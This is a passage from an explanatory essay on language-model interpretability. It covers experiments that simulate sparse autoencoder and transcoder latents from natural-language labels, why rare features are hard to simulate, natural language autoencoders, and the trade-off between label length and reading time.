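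5. They combined the latents' directions according to these predictions, put the result back into Pythia, and measured how well it predicted the next token.

With 10,000 texts, this took about 327 million predictions. The usual measure of the damage is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Pythia's own cross-entropy on these texts was 3.19. To make the increases easier to interpret, Paulo and Belrose compared them with earlier versions of Pythia that had seen only part of its training data:

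| Change to Pythia 160M | Performs like a version trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with all activations simulated | 10–15% of the data |
| Transcoder output set to zero | About the same as simulated |
| Sparse autoencoder with its real activations | About 10% of the data |

So 327 million predictions from 32,768 labels were worth about as much as no predictions at all. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, gives a common way of putting such results on a scale:

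recovered = (CE_zero − CE_replaced) / (CE_zero − CE_original)

Each CE is a cross-entropy. A score of 1 means the replacement works as well as the original, and 0 means it works no better than using zeros. The fully simulated layer would score close to 0.

Paulo and Belrose also simulated only some of the latents and kept the real activations of the others. When they chose the latents with the best detection scores, the model did slightly better than if the same latents had been set to zero. When they chose latents at random, it did worse than with zeroing. At least with this simulator, then, simulating latents from typical labels hurt the model more than setting them to zero.

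A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's internal state after the same layer gave similar results. Doing only as well as zeros is an even weaker result there, because zeroing the internal state removes what all the earlier layers have computed for that token, while zeroing a feedforward layer's output removes only what that layer adds.

### Why rare features are so hard to simulate

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and a simulator recognises every one of its activations but also wrongly predicts activity on 1 percent of the other tokens. In 10,000 tokens, it will find the one real activation and add about 100 false ones. In general, the precision of the predictions is

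precision = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

where p is the feature's activation density, s is the sensitivity (the share of active tokens the simulator recognises) and c is the specificity (the share of inactive tokens it correctly leaves alone). With p = 0.0001, s = 1 and c = 0.99, precision is just under 1 percent.

On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, the same predictions have a balanced accuracy of 0.995. The label might even look perfect, because a simulator that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes on 100 inactive examples (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A standard detection test is much too small to tell whether a label for a rare feature is specific enough.

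The false activations also add up across the dictionary, since the simulator has to judge every latent on every token. EleutherAI describes a related set of experiments by Paulo and Belrose on Gemma 2 9B, which has a larger dictionary:

| | Pythia transcoder | Gemma 2 9B autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 32,768 | 131,000 |
| Active on a typical token | 32 | About 50 |
| Specificity of the simulator | About 80% | About 90% |
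| False activations per token | About 6,500 | About 13,000 |
| Specificity needed for no more false activations than true ones | 99.90% | 99.96% |

Paulo and Belrose kept only the 32 highest predictions, which prevents most of the thousands of false activations from reaching the model. But a false activation can still displace a true one from the 32. Rescaling the predictions raised specificity but lowered sensitivity, because it also set many correct predictions to zero. Without rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained, and simulating even 20 percent of the latents ruined its performance.

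### Which latents, and how strongly

The experiments on Gemma test each part of the simulator's job separately, which shows which part is hardest. In the easiest version, the simulator only has to recognise the active latents. Researchers leave all the inactive latents off and supply the real strength of each active latent it recognises. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42 percent of the active latents from labels based on the whole activation range, and 34 percent from labels based on the strongest excerpts.

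That can be enough for coherent text, according to EleutherAI, because strongly active latents are easier to recognise and matter most. Keeping only the strongest 20 percent of the active latents, with their real activations, brought Gemma's predictions roughly as close to normal as the full dictionary did. But the results varied a lot. The model's predictions could be completely different from normal if the simulator missed some of the strongest latents, even when it recognised more than half of the active ones.

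Identifying the inactive latents is much harder. Even when the researchers counted only predictions that Llama was more than 99.9 percent sure of, about 170 latents remained, and these rarely included an active one. Activation strength is also hard to predict. Among latents known to be active, the correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.16 for labels from the whole range and 0.21 for labels from the strongest excerpts. Either the labels or the simulator could be causing these errors.

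### What the failure says about the sentences

Paulo and Belrose conclude that better performance will require more detailed explanations, by which they mainly mean more specific ones. They suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that it describes what distinguishes them. That might change "the word stop" to "stop after don't", which is still a short label. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that one sentence is enough but explainers write the wrong one.

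In terms of the split introduced at the start, the experiment measures E(L, S), the error with the explainer's label and an actual simulator, rather than E(L*, R), the error that would remain with the best sentence and a competent reader. It also adds errors from the dictionary and from rescaling the predictions, neither of which the split includes.

Llama 3 8B is a small model, and a reader who understood the labels better might make far fewer false predictions. The Gemma experiments offer some evidence against this. Llama 3.1 70B recognised 44 percent of the active latents, barely more than the 8B model. Training the 8B model for the task improved its specificity but lowered its sensitivity to 28 percent. Telling the simulator each label's detection or fuzzing score helped most, raising sensitivity to 57 or 58 percent, so a reader evidently benefits from knowing how far to trust a label.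 But both simulators are Llama models, and neither is close to the competent reader in the definition.

**Poor calibration.** The rescaling step requires an estimate of how a latent's predictions are distributed, and Paulo and Belrose had enough compute to make predictions on only 10,000 texts per latent. An average latent is active on one token in 1,024, or about ten of those texts, which leaves little data for the estimate. With only 1,000 texts, the results were much worse. When they instead rescaled the predictions using the real activations on the test texts, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. This rescaling used information about how many of the texts should activate each latent, though not which ones. The result suggests that the labels contain useful information that the main experiment lost. Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 texts would be enough to beat zeroing without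 the real activations, but they didn't have the compute to check.

The transcoder was already a poor substitute for the layer before any labels were involved. For a sense of scale, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that replacing Pythia 160M's internal states with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.16, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 15 percent. Part of this increase comes from the autoencoder's design. Letting the direction of greatest variation bypass the autoencoder cut the increase by 44 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 8 percent in Pythia 160M.

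Simulated activations did much worse than real ones in the same dictionary, so the dictionary can't explain the difference. It makes the experiment less sensitive, though, because the transcoder at its best does only modestly better than the transcoder set to zero. Calibration clearly explains part of the failure, but it is unknown how much of the rest is due to the labels and how much to the simulator.

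A better experiment would hold the dictionary, the simulator and the rescaling constant and change only the descriptions. It could include some latents whose exact description is known, such as one that is active on every "forever" and on nothing else. If the simulator also produced many false activations for these latents, the cause would be the simulator or the rescaling, since the descriptions could not be improved.

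For the other latents, researchers could compare four descriptions:

- the original sentence;
- a sentence belonging to another latent that is active about as often;
- a new sentence written to exclude near misses;
- five sentences written from the same texts as the new one.

The borrowed sentence would show how well the simulator does without relevant information. If the new sentence did as well as the five, the explainer would be at fault. If only the five sentences helped, that would be evidence that one sentence is too short, particularly if several attempts at a better sentence had failed. The top of the scoring scale should be the transcoder's performance with its real activations, so that the scores exclude the dictionary's error.

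### Replacing parts of a model with richer descriptions

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Pythia experiment with a stronger simulator or longer labels. The nearest results from 2026 replace other things. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced attention heads with short programs that determine where each head attends. Starting with the heads the programs matched best, 30 to 40 percent of a model's heads could be replaced before the model got worse at answering questions. Many of the remaining heads had no good program.

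This is encouraging for formal languages, but as with Pythia, it matters how well the model would do if researchers simply removed the same heads. A head is also a much larger unit than a latent, and a model has far fewer heads to describe.

Natural language autoencoders describe one internal state at a time and can rebuild a state from a description, which allows another kind of replacement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, then replaced the model's state at the line break with the state rebuilt from the edited text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, this consistently changed the rhyme to "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. In Claude Opus 4.6, the full replacement didn't change the rhyme, although steering with the edited text sometimes had.

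A successful replacement wouldn't prove that the description was true, since the autoencoder that started from Claude's deliberately bad guesses rebuilt states nearly as well as the normal one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests this may be because even the bad guesses usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph, which is about that token, explained 67 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the normal one.

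More training can make the problem worse. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or the period in which a book was written. They point out that an autoencoder could achieve good reconstruction by repeating the text the model had read. Briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate.

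The Pythia experiment is better protected against this because an explainer writes each latent's label before the simulator receives the test text, so the label can't contain passages from it. If labels like these ever let a model run normally, that would be strong evidence that they describe when the latents are active.

### Description length

Longer descriptions may make a simulator more accurate, but someone has to read them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this trade-off between accuracy and length as a problem of sending messages. Suppose one person wants to send a model's internal states to another. The sender first provides the dictionary, and then for each token lists which latents are active and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total for a given accuracy. An upper bound on the bits per token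 is roughly

L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits for each activation, and D is the number of latents in the dictionary. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 65 active latents out of 25,000. At 7 bits per activation, that comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the internal state at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

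The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one is active for any text. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets of their formula instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The typical autoencoder still has the shortest description of the three, though by less than they claim, and it is the only one that loses information.

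Making a dictionary as sparse as possible can be a mistake, because a sparser dictionary can take more bits to encode. Suppose a tenth of all tokens are in questions and a tenth are in texts about cooking, and the two are independent, so 1 percent are in questions about cooking. A dictionary could have two latents, "questions" and "cooking". Or it could have three that are never active together: questions about other subjects, statements about cooking, and questions about cooking. The three-latent version is sparser, with 0.19 active latents per token instead of 0.20, but its on-off signals take 0.95 bits per token instead of 0.94. The two latents also have simpler labels, because neither needs an exception. If questions and cooking nearly always occurred together, the three-latent version would take fewer bits.

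Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition they call independent additivity. A person must be able to understand each latent separately, and understanding several together must require nothing more. A label such as "words beginning with S, unless a more specific latent takes over" fails this condition, however short it is.

### What a million labels take to read

This calculation includes the bits needed to send activations, but not those needed to explain what the latents mean. The dictionary adds a fixed number of bits, which Ayonrinde and colleagues can neglect when there is enough data. But a person has to learn the meaning of every latent from its label, and this may take more work than reading the activations.

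Suppose a sentence has 15 words and a person reads 250 words per minute for 2,000 hours a year. Reading every label once would take:

| Dictionary | One sentence each | Five sentences each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents | 1,000 hours, or half a year | 5,000 hours, or 2.5 years |
| 16 million latents | 16,000 hours, or 8 years | 80,000 hours, or 40 years |

The second row uses the size of the dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. These times don't include checking the labels against excerpts. Spending one minute on the excerpts for each of a million latents would add 16,700 hours, so label length matters less if researchers verify the labels.

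A researcher is more likely to look up the latents active on a particular token than to read a whole dictionary. With 65 active latents, as in the GPT-2 example, one-sentence labels come to 975 words, or about four minutes of reading. Five-sentence labels come to 4,875 words, or almost 20 minutes. A natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activations on that token would be about 500 tokens long, shorter than the one-sentence labels combined, though it may contain more false claims.

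The extra length matters much less for a simulator than for a person. The instructions that Paulo and Belrose gave Llama are already longer than five short sentences, and the simulator has to read them for every prediction. A dictionary could store a long description for machines and a short one for people. Researchers could also write five sentences only for the 10% of latents whose short labels scored worst, which would cut the reading time for a million latents from 5,000 hours to 1,400.
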